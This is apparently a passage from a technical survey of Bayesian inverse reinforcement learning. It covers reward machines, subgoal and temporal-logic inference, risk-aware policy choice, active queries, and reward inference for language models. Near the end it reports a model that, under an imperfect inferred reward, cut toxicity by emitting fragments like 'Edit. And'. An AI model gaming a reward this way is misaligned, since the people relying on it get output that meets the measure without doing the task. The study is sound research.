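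The walker moves along a corridor of three cells, with the key at the left end, a hall in the middle and the door at the right end. From the hall it can step left or right, and from either end it can only step back. It starts in the hall, goes left for the key, returns, and goes right to the door, so it makes only two choices, both in the hall. Under a reward that ignores history, it steps left from the hall with a fixed probability p, so the two choices have probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The best-fitting reward of this kind makes the walker indifferent between the key and the door, with p = 1/2.

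One remedy is to add "has the key" to the state, so that "at the door AND has the key" becomes an ordinary composite feature. This requires knowing in advance that the key matters. Recording every landmark the agent has visited avoids that requirement, but with 20 landmarks it could multiply the number of states by about a million.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards. It has a fixed set of nodes, including a starting node. Each state of the MDP has a label, such as "key". When the agent enters a state, the current node and the label together determine the next node and the reward. Three nodes are enough for the corridor.

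| Current node | Label "key" | Label "door" | Label "hall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | go to "has key", reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| has key | stay, reward 0 | go to "finished", reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| finished | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

The node holds everything about the past that affects the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward is therefore Markovian over pairs of an MDP state and a node, and that standard planning and learning algorithms work on these pairs.

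The corridor has nine such pairs. With γ = 0.9, stepping left from the hall is worth 0.81 before the walker has the key, and stepping right is worth 0.66. After that, left is still worth 0.81, but right is worth 1. At β = 50, the walker goes left and then right with probability above 0.999. Ten demonstrations would favour this machine over any reward without memory by a factor of about a million.

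### Inferring the machine from behaviour

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extends Bayesian IRL to reward machines. A hypothesis R is now a whole machine, with a table of next nodes and a table of rewards. The labels, the number of nodes and the possible reward values are known in advance. Even the corridor, with three nodes, three labels and two reward values, has 6⁹ possible machines, or about 10 million.

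Each observation must also include a history, so the demonstrations become triples (sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ), where λᵢ is the sequence of labels up to the time of aᵢ. To score a machine, the learner runs each λᵢ through it to find the node yᵢ it reaches, then solves the MDP whose states are state-node pairs. The posterior has the same form as before, with Q*(sᵢ,yᵢ,aᵢ) in place of Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ) in the softmax.

The prior favours machines with few nonzero rewards and few moves between nodes. Each table entry has a 3/4 chance of a zero reward and a 3/5 chance of staying at the same node. The corridor's machine has eight zero rewards and seven entries that stay at the same node, which makes it about 280 times as probable as it would be under a uniform prior.

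Topper and colleagues look for a single best machine because it is unclear what the average of several machines would mean. They use simulated annealing, which resembles MCMC but searches for the highest point of a distribution. Its temperature T starts high, so the search accepts most moves at first, and then falls. The search got stuck when it changed one table entry at a time, so each proposal gives every entry some probability of changing, which also falls over time. The search rejects machines with unreachable nodes or only zero rewards.

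Ordinary annealing raises the whole posterior ratio to the power 1/T. With thousands of observed choices and a high β, the likelihood ratio is so extreme that the prior has almost no influence. Topper and colleagues therefore apply the temperature to the likelihood alone, and accept a move from R to R̃ with probability

min(1, [p(D|R̃)/p(D|R)]^(1/T) × p(R̃)/p(R)).

They use the same formula, with T at its lowest value, to choose the final answer. That value was between 50 and 300 in their tests, so the method does not return the true MAP estimate. At T = 200, for example, 25,000 observed choices carry only as much weight relative to the prior as 125 would in Bayes' theorem.

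The tests used three small grid worlds, all with β = 50. In "recharge", the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet it has to dry off with a towel first. In "coffee", it carries coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. "Two coffees" adds a choice between weak coffee, worth 1 on delivery, and strong coffee, worth 2.

| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
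|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the true machine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 of 25 steps | 100 of 100 steps | 300 of 100 steps |
| Machines sampled per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner beat the expert in two of the worlds because only the expert's actions were noisy. The inferred machine was exactly right only for "coffee". For "recharge", it rewarded charging while wet, so it did not capture why the towel was needed. The expert had rarely charged while wet, and the best route had no water on it, so the error did not hurt the learner's performance there. On a map where the shortest route crosses water, a learner using the same machine would go through it.

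Topper and colleagues say in their abstract that their method "compares favorably" with an earlier one that learns only binary rewards, under which a history either satisfies the task or doesn't, but they never ran the two side by side. The earlier method, published by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues in 2017, first checks every pair of hypotheses to see whether one implies the other. That was feasible for the 930 hypotheses in its original test, but millions of machines form trillions of pairs, which would take weeks or months to check. The comparison therefore shows that the new method can search a larger space and represent rewards of different sizes, but not that it is more accurate on binary tasks. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) had meanwhile sped up a different computation, estimating the posterior probability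 of a binary task in time that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the length of an episode.

### What perfect knowledge of the policy would reveal

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, ask which reward machines a learner could recover if it knew exactly how the expert acts after every history up to some length. Their method, which is not Bayesian, requires two histories to lead to different nodes of the machine if the expert acts differently after them in the same state. A logic solver then looks for the smallest machine that meets all these constraints.

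Histories of |S|u² labels are provably enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For the corridor, that is 27 labels. Much shorter histories can be enough. In a task of patrolling four rooms in order, the guarantee requires 256 labels, but histories of six labels ruled out every machine except the true one and copies of it with renamed nodes.

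In another task, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After it succeeds or fails, it has nothing more to gain and moves at random, so the two outcomes look the same to an observer. More than 1,000 four-node machines fitted the behaviour. When the researchers allowed only three nodes, one machine remained, but it was smaller than the true one. A Bayesian learner would face the same ambiguity, and its answer would depend on its prior.

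All these methods need someone to supply the labels. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the same three researchers instead have the solver infer each state's label together with the reward machine.

### Splitting the demonstrations into subgoals

A simpler approach is to divide the demonstrations into parts and explain each part with its own reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) assigns each observed choice to one subgoal, which is a single state with a positive reward. All other states have zero reward. The expert chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax over their values under the current subgoal's reward.

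The number of subgoals comes from a Chinese restaurant process, a relative of the Indian buffet process that assigns each observed choice (a customer) to exactly one subgoal (a table). Choice i joins a subgoal that already has c choices with probability c/(i − 1 + η), and starts a new one with probability η/(i − 1 + η). With η = 1, the expected number of subgoals under the prior is about five for 100 choices.

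The walker's two choices in the hall show how the data affect this number. Suppose the walker almost never errs and each of the three cells is equally likely to be a subgoal. If both choices share one subgoal, it must be the hall, which leaves the walker indifferent between left and right. The two choices then have probability 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. If each choice has its own subgoal, each choice has probability 1/2, and the pair has probability 1/4. With η = 1 the prior gives one and two subgoals equal probability, so the posterior probability of two is 0.75 after a single demonstration.

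For larger problems, Michini and How use MCMC, alternating between reassigning each choice to a subgoal and resampling each subgoal's location. (Their printed formula for a subgoal's location adds the likelihoods of its choices, but it should multiply them.) They consider only states that the expert visited as subgoals, so they can solve the MDP once for each of these states before sampling starts. In a 400-state grid, solving these MDPs took 15.3 seconds, and each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

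In the main test, an expert gave five demonstrations of a loop that visited three places and returned to the start. Three methods that assume a single reward function, including ordinary Bayesian IRL, never settled on a policy that matched the expert's. The subgoal method found all four true subgoals. The test favoured this method because the expert actually pursued one subgoal after another.

However, the posterior does not depend on the order of the walker's choices, so the learner finds out that the key and the door matter but not that the key comes first. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out a related problem, which is that the model predicts the subgoal in a new state according to how many choices each subgoal already has, wherever the agent is. Michini and How suggest visiting the subgoals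 in the order of the demonstrations, but this step comes after the inference and doesn't improve it.

Šošić and colleagues build the context into the prior. Each choice links either to itself or to another choice, and a link between two choices is less likely the further apart they are in time. Linked choices share a subgoal, so the prior favours an expert who stays with one subgoal for a while. Another version links nearby states instead, but it allows only one subgoal per state, so it could not represent the walker's opposite choices in the hall.

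They also rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. This gives β the same meaning in every task and corrects the ordinary softmax's tendency to place subgoals in corners and against walls. But the model no longer distinguishes high stakes from low ones. A disastrous action and a nearly harmless one are equally unlikely if each is the worse of two available actions.

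The time-based version located subgoals with over 70% less error on average than Michini and How's model, measured against subgoals the researchers had marked by hand in movements that people taught a robot arm by guiding it. In simulated problems where only a few states had rewards, both subgoal methods needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that fit one overall reward. When many states had rewards, Michini and How's model performed much worse, while the version that links nearby states still did best.

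### Inferring rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The walker's task is

F key ∧ F door ∧ (¬door U key),

which requires the walker to reach the key and the door eventually, and not to reach the door until it has reached the key.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) computes a posterior over formulas of this kind. Each formula joins three sorts of clause with AND: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must complete, and pairs of subtasks it must complete in a certain order. The prior includes each candidate condition and subtask with probability 0.8. The researchers try three priors for the order of the subtasks: one arranges them in a single chain, one in several separate chains, and one in branching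 trees.

Their likelihood gives a demonstration a score proportional to 2^N if it satisfies a formula with N clauses, and a very low score if it violates the formula. It does not model how the expert chooses. Stricter formulas have more clauses, so they score higher as long as the demonstrations satisfy them. The walker's formula has three clauses, so each demonstration doubles its odds against the two-clause formula that omits the order, and five demonstrations multiply those odds by 32. When the researchers gave every satisfied formula the same score, the posterior favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task.

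In simulated navigation tasks with five places to visit, ten demonstrations were enough to rank the true formula among the five most probable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), an extended version of the work, also reports a harder case with four places in a fixed order, where inference with the tree prior had not recovered the full order after 30 demonstrations.

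Six people also gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces. The true rules included placing the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the top five. With the tree prior, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, which was a common habit but not a true rule. People broke it in only four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues designed the penalty so that one violation cancels four demonstrations that satisfy a formula, which leaves plenty of support for the extra rule.

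The extended version can also learn from failures. On 24 simulated air-combat missions, it predicted an expert's verdicts better than neural networks did, with scores of 0.67 to 0.88 compared with 0.48 to 0.53. But its formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also required the attackers to release their weapons, only because that usually happened in successful missions.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) relaxes the yes-or-no form by inferring an automaton with probabilities on its transitions, which can represent preferences as well as requirements. The automaton inferred from 1,000 simulated sequences required a robot to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, but preferably the wreck first. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the wreck, the robot visited the fish first and still completed the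 task.

### Choosing between the three approaches

| | Reward machine | Subgoals | Temporal-logic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can express | Any history that its nodes can track, with rewards of different sizes | Places to reach, one at a time | "Always", "eventually" and "before", without degrees |
| Demonstrations in the main tests | 100 to 1,000 | 4 or 5 for loop tasks | About 10 to 71 |
| Assumes that the expert | Is near-optimal for the whole task | Is near-optimal for the current subgoal | Completes the task acceptably |
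| Needs in advance | Transition probabilities, labels, number of nodes, reward values | Transition probabilities | Relevant events and candidate subtasks |

The methods cannot be ranked fairly by the number of demonstrations they used, because the tasks differed and Topper and colleagues do not report how their method performs with fewer. Reward machines probably do need more data, because learning them requires the most inference.

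The assumptions about the expert matter more. Suppose the key lies between the hall and the door, so the walker passes it on every trip. A reward machine that requires the key and one that ignores it predict the same path, so the demonstrations are equally likely under both. The temporal-logic method would still double the odds of "key before door" each time, even though the walker could not have avoided the key. If a clumsy expert wanders before fetching the key, the true reward machine becomes less probable, but the temporal-logic score doesn't change as long as the order is right.

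Temporal logic therefore suits demonstrators who are unskilled but follow the rules, provided the demonstrations come from varied layouts, so that the learner doesn't mistake accidents of one layout for rules. Subgoals are a good choice when there are few demonstrations and the landmarks are unknown. A reward machine is worth the extra data and computation when the apprentice has to weigh rewards of different sizes, such as when deciding whether stronger coffee justifies a longer walk.

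## Using the posterior: choosing a policy, measuring risk, asking for more data

A posterior covers many reward functions, but an apprentice can follow only one policy at a time. To choose one, Ramachandran and Amir proposed averaging the rewards over the posterior and finding the optimal policy for that average. They proved that this minimises the expected loss, although they stated the theorem too broadly.

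### The policy that is best on average

The state values of a fixed policy π are V^π(R) = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π is its transition matrix. This is linear in R, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹E[R].

The expected value of a policy is therefore its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value at every state. The loss at state s is V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R), and its first term does not depend on π, so the same policy also minimises the expected loss at every state. It therefore minimises any weighted sum of these expected losses, such as one weighting each state by how often the apprentice starts there.

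With equal prior probabilities, the walker's posterior was 0.74 for H1, 0.09 for H2 and 0.18 for H3. The mean rewards are 0.74 for "both", 0.09 for "blue only", 0 for "neither" and −1.56 for "red only", so the apprentice chooses "both". This is a mistake only under H2, where it earns 1 less than the best choice, so the expected loss is 0.09.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm of the losses, which raises each state's loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Their proof shows that the expected loss is smallest at each state and concludes that the expected norm is smallest too. This holds for p = 1, where the norm is just the sum, but not for p = 2. Suppose there are two start states and two equally likely reward functions, with these losses:

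| Start state and action | Loss under first reward | Loss under second reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 1, action b | 0 | 1.01 | 0.505 |
| State 2, action x | 1.01 | 0 | 0.505 |
| State 2, action y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward chooses a and y. Under either reward function, it loses 1 in one state and nothing in the other, so the expected 2-norm of its losses is 1. Choosing a and x instead gives a 2-norm of √(1² + 1.01²), or 1.42, under the first reward function and 0 under the second, for an average of 0.71. The policy for the mean reward is therefore not the best one. It is also worse if only the largest loss counts, with an average of 1 compared with 0.505 for a and x.

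The 2-norm favours a and x because it counts two losses of 1 under the same reward function as 1.41 instead of 2. But if the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its expected loss is slightly higher with a and x (0.5025) than with a and y (0.5). The summed loss is therefore the natural measure for a learner that aims to maximise expected return, and Ramachandran and Amir used it in their experiments.

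If a learner cares only about expected return and will learn nothing more, two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if one is much wider. In Choi and Kim's tests, the MAP estimate usually lost less value than the mean. These results do not contradict the theorem, because it concerns the average loss over an accurate posterior and their sampler was slow to converge.

A posterior does not guarantee a better policy than a good single estimate. Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL on 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games and compared it with IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function. QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740. Both differences are within the margin of error.

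### Value at risk and performance bounds

The spread does matter to a learner that wants to avoid bad outcomes. Let Z be the loss of a policy when the reward function is drawn from the posterior. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number z for which

P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

When the apprentice chooses "both", its loss is 0 with probability 0.913 and 1 with probability 0.087. The value at risk is therefore 0 at the 90% level and 1 at the 95% level. At the 90% level, it would still be 0 if the loss under H2 were 100, because value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. CVaR at the 90% level is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, so it would rise from 0.87 to 87 in that case.

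Brown and Niekum use value at risk to bound how much a policy might lose. They sample reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each one, and sort the losses. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the value at risk at the 95% level. To allow for sampling error, they take a slightly larger loss, the 961st, which gives an upper bound on the value at risk with 95% confidence. Their formula assumes independent samples, so a chain of similar MCMC samples should count as fewer independent samples. The method can evaluate any policy, including a hand-written one.

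They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with perfect demonstrations. It exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. It was a correct upper limit in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which does not use a posterior, exceeded the true loss by 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine. The loss in these grids cannot exceed 10, so the earlier bound provided no information. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound was with one.

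Syed and Schapire's guarantee does not depend on a prior or a softmax model of the expert, whereas Brown and Niekum's bound is only as good as the posterior. The true rewards in the test were also random, much as the uniform prior assumed.

A driving test shows how the bound can help choose between policies. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They then bounded the losses of three policies, once with the posterior and once with a simpler worst-case method. The worst-case method compares how often each feature occurs under the policy and in the demonstration, and assumes the driver cares only about the feature with the largest difference.

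| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case method ranks the safe policy last because that policy keeps to the right lane, which differs more from the demonstration than a few collisions do. The demonstrator's choices make a strong lane preference implausible, but the worst-case method does not use this evidence.

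A learner can also change its policy to reduce the risk. In a small grid with white and red cells, a single demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. Under the most likely reward function, red was only slightly worse, so the optimal policy crossed red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy's action in one state at a time, each time choosing the change that lowered the value at risk the most, and the resulting policy avoided red.

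### Cautious policies in practice

Bajgar and colleagues compared policies for the mean reward with policies that maximise CVaR, on the same 100 random 8 × 8 grids they used to check QVIRL's posterior. They applied CVaR to the return, not the loss, so a cautious policy still earns a reasonable return in the worst 10% of cases. In the table, returns under the true reward are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's samples as the posterior.

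| Policy | True return | Expected return under the posterior | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

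As the theorem predicts, ValueWalk's policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return under the posterior. The policy that is optimal for the true reward does much worse by that measure, because it enters states that the demonstrations did not cover and whose rewards, given what the apprentice knows, might be negative.

Choosing a cautious CVaR policy helped less than one might expect. With ValueWalk, it improved the worst cases by 2.2 points and lowered expected return by 4.4. With QVIRL, it improved the worst cases by only 0.7 points and lowered expected return by 16.8. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior, on which a CVaR policy depends, less accurately than its mean.

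They also write that CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's mean return actually rose greatly. AVRIL's policy for the mean reward was worse than random, so avoiding what looked risky was an improvement. The results give little reason to use CVaR with QVIRL in tasks like these. With an accurate posterior, CVaR reduced the mean return modestly, which may be acceptable where a bad outcome would be catastrophic.

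### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can ask for more demonstrations can reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In active IRL, the learner chooses a starting state and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. To choose, the learner scores each possible starting state by how useful it expects the demonstration to be.

One score is the expected information gain about the reward,

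E_r E_τ[log p(τ|r,s₀) − log p(τ|s₀,D)],

where s₀ is the starting state, r is a reward drawn from the posterior, and τ is a demonstration by an expert with that reward. The gain is large when the candidate rewards predict different behaviour, and zero when they all predict the same behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this score Reward-EIG.

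However, the most informative question about the reward may not be the most useful one for choosing a policy. Suppose the learner can offer the walker a choice between two cells. The table gives the expected information in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Choice offered | Information about the reward | Information about whether "both" is a best cell |
|---|---|---|
| "red only" or "both" | 0.104 | 0.005 |
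| "blue only" or "both" | 0.046 | 0.029 |

The first question is useful for separating H1, under which the walker picks "both" 95% of the time, from H3, under which it picks at random. But the apprentice can safely choose "both" under either hypothesis. Choosing "both" is a mistake only under H2, which the second question tests better.

A single answer to the second question would not change the apprentice's policy. Even if the walker picked "blue only", the mean reward of "both" would still be 0.57, compared with 0.18 for "blue only". Three such answers in a row would be needed to reverse the order. Information gain counts each of these steps, whereas a score that counted only the immediate improvement in the policy would be zero.

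*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces PAC-EIG, a score for choosing which demonstration to request when the goal is to learn a policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy loses less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and each alternative action, the learner sorts its possible loss into three classes: zero, less than ε(1 − γ), and anything larger. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because losing that much at every step adds up to ε after discounting. The learner then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these classes.

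The researchers prove that the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach this standard is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h is at most log(3)·|S||A|(|A| − 1). This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert. It is no use for planning a budget, though. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

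In practice the learner needed far fewer queries. One version weights each state by how often the apprentice visits it. In 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting states, this version met the standard with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 single-action queries, and its true loss was zero. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did no better than Reward-EIG or a simpler rule based on risk. When every state was a possible start, all of these rules performed about equally well.

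*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces the risk-based rule, ActiveVaR. The learner computes the value at risk of its current policy from each possible starting state, asks about the state where it is highest, and stops once that maximum falls below a threshold. In one grid with few informative states, choosing starting states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

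Brown and colleagues also tried queries in which the robot performs a trajectory and a person marks the good and bad parts. ActiveVaR learned less per query than a method based on information gain, but it took 0.01 seconds to choose each query, while the other method took 866 seconds. In a table-setting task, where a robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon, they used simulated demonstrations and then checked the learned rewards on a real robot. Asking about the riskiest of 50 random table layouts led to smaller placement errors than asking about a random one.

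ActiveVaR has a weakness when the expert demonstrates only one action at a time. The loss from a starting state may come from a decision ten steps later, in which case seeing the first action does not help.

Simpler rules can fail completely. One rule, published in 2023, is to request demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The PAC researchers tested it in a grid with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave. All actions in jail are equally good, so the expert chooses at random there. The rule therefore led to repeated queries about the jail, which provided no useful information. Both information-gain scores led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

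An older rule, from 2009, selects states to query based on uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other is worth either 5 or 7. With β = 2, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.999994 if it is worth 7. The rule treats these as two different policies, so it may select this state even though the learner already knows which action is better.

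All these rules need a posterior that updates properly on new data. Bajgar and colleagues tested three inference methods with Reward-EIG in 8 × 8 grids, using up to 30 queries. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. In the simulated spacecraft task, QVIRL learned much faster with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random queries. ActiveVaR is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute and has a natural stopping rule. Information gain is better suited to studying the reward itself, and the weighted PAC score is better suited to tasks that always begin in the same few places.

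### Machines that remain uncertain about what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed three principles for beneficial AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues describe Bayesian IRL as one way to put these principles into practice. The prior represents the initial uncertainty, the demonstrations are the human behaviour, and the learner chooses the apprentice policy to satisfy the preferences it infers.

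The theorem on the mean reward shows that a machine that maximises expected return and can learn nothing more about the reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the mean reward. Uncertainty affects its behaviour only if it can still learn something, for instance by asking a person or watching what they do next.

In the walker's example, the apprentice expects to lose 0.09 by choosing "both", so learning the true reward before a single choice is worth at most 0.09. If asking would lose more reward than that, the apprentice should act without asking. Before 100 such choices, the same knowledge is worth up to 9. A machine therefore has more reason to ask when it will use the answer many times or when a mistake could lose a lot of reward. That reason disappears once its posterior becomes narrow, even if the inferred reward is wrong.

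### Inferring the rewards of language models

Text generation fits the MDP framework easily. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transitions are deterministic. But a language model has tens of thousands of actions in every state, so researchers have used variational methods instead of MCMC.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL to this setting. Its method, AVA, infers a Gaussian distribution over the reward of each token. AVA can learn from demonstrations of good responses alone, or from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The usual model for pairs is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of preferring one response is a softmax over the two rewards.

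The evaluation measured how often the inferred reward was higher for the response that people had chosen. On helpfulness data, AVA was right 74.8% of the time with one small language model, compared with 67.6% for Bradley–Terry. On harmlessness data, with another model, AVA was right 70.3% of the time and Bradley–Terry 70.0%. A version trained on only the chosen responses did best in two of the six comparisons, so demonstrations alone can provide much of the information.

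Cai and colleagues then used the rewards to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On helpfulness, AVA's responses won 1.8% of comparisons with Bradley–Terry's, lost 1.0% and tied the rest. On text summaries, they won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. The fine-tuning maximised the mean of the inferred rewards, so it did not use the uncertainty directly. The researchers also did not test whether the uncertainty was accurate, which matters because AVRIL was badly overconfident in the grid-world tests.

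Cai and Yuan (2026), in *X-KD*, apply AVRIL to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher model. Their method trains the student to imitate the teacher, infers a reward that would explain the teacher's behaviour, and keeps the student consistent with that reward. The gains were small. For the smallest student, the summarisation score rose from 13.62 without the inferred reward to 13.81 with it, and accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 12.35%. Cai and Yuan judged the method by the student's performance, which does not show whether the inferred reward was the teacher's.

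Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested the inferred reward more directly in *The Alignment Auditor*, using models whose training objective they knew. They trained language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover this reward from the models' behaviour. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original model and assumed the trained model's completion had the higher reward.

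Each prompt is a one-step problem, like the walker's choice of cell. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion. It was also higher for a randomly chosen non-toxic text than for a toxic one with probability 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger one. When Bou and colleagues repeated the experiment with helpfulness as the objective, the reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly for both models.

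The most persuasive check was to retrain the original 1-billion-parameter model with the inferred reward. With the posterior mean from the second round or later, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. With the first round's posterior mean, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", so this early reward was not safe to optimise even though it fitted the data reasonably well. Bou and colleagues retrained only with the posterior mean, so they did not test whether penalising uncertainty would have prevented this.

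The uncertainty was useful in another test, where irrelevant keywords were inserted into some texts. The variance of the reward distinguished these texts from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

Two other checks by Bou and colleagues are weaker than they look. With this likelihood and a Gaussian approximation, the best-fitting variance of each weight can only shrink or stay the same, whatever the data, so even randomly labelled pairs would make the learner more certain. The shrinking of the posterior over the five rounds, which they cite as evidence that they are resolving the ambiguity, is therefore weak support for that claim. Conflicting data would not make the posterior expand either, contrary to their suggestion. They also report good calibration, but their figures are inconsistent.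 If the reward ranks 24.8% of pairs wrongly, the mean squared error of its probabilities must be at least 0.062 on the same pairs, and they report 0.053.

The audit shows that Bayesian IRL can recover a useful approximation of a simple, known objective when both the original and the trained model are available. It used small models, 20-token completions and a reward that a weighted sum could approximate fairly well. Finding an unknown objective in a much larger model that acts over many steps would be considerably harder.

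Bayesian averaging over rewards is also spreading to methods that do not infer rewards from demonstrations. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a reward model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. The score is the weighted average of a small set of reward models that approximates the posterior.

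## What goes wrong when the expert is not near-optimal

At β = 1, with equal prior probabilities, the walker's three choices give H1, the true reward, a posterior probability of 0.74. Suppose the learner instead assumes β = 5, which means that a walker with H1's preferences would choose "both" 99% of the time. The choices then have a likelihood of 0.0065 under H1 and 0.0156 under H3, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.29 for H1, almost zero for H2 and 0.71 for H3. Because the learner overestimates the walker's skill, it treats one slip as evidence that the walker does not care where it goes.

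More demonstrations make this worse. If the walker's real β is 1, each further choice multiplies the odds of H3 against H1 by about 3 on average. Any assumed β above about 2.5 eventually leads to the same wrong conclusion.

The learner could avoid the error by considering rewards of different sizes. Suppose it adds a fourth hypothesis, with H1's rewards divided by 5. At β = 5 this hypothesis makes the same predictions as H1 at β = 1, and its posterior probability is 0.75. The mixed model described earlier, in which 10% of choices are random, also helps. With β = 5 for the other choices, it gives the original H1 a posterior probability of 0.62.

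### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The softmax treats mistakes as independent random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also make systematic mistakes, and that these repeated mistakes mislead a learner that models errors only as noise.

Procrastination is an example. A student can write an essay on any day. Writing takes effort worth 3 that day and brings a later benefit worth 4 at the time of writing, so writing today is worth 1 and, with γ = 0.9, writing tomorrow is worth 0.9. But this student gives everything after today half its proper weight. The benefit of writing today then counts as 2 against an effort of 3, so writing today seems worth −1, while writing tomorrow seems worth 0.45. The student waits, and makes the same choice the next day.

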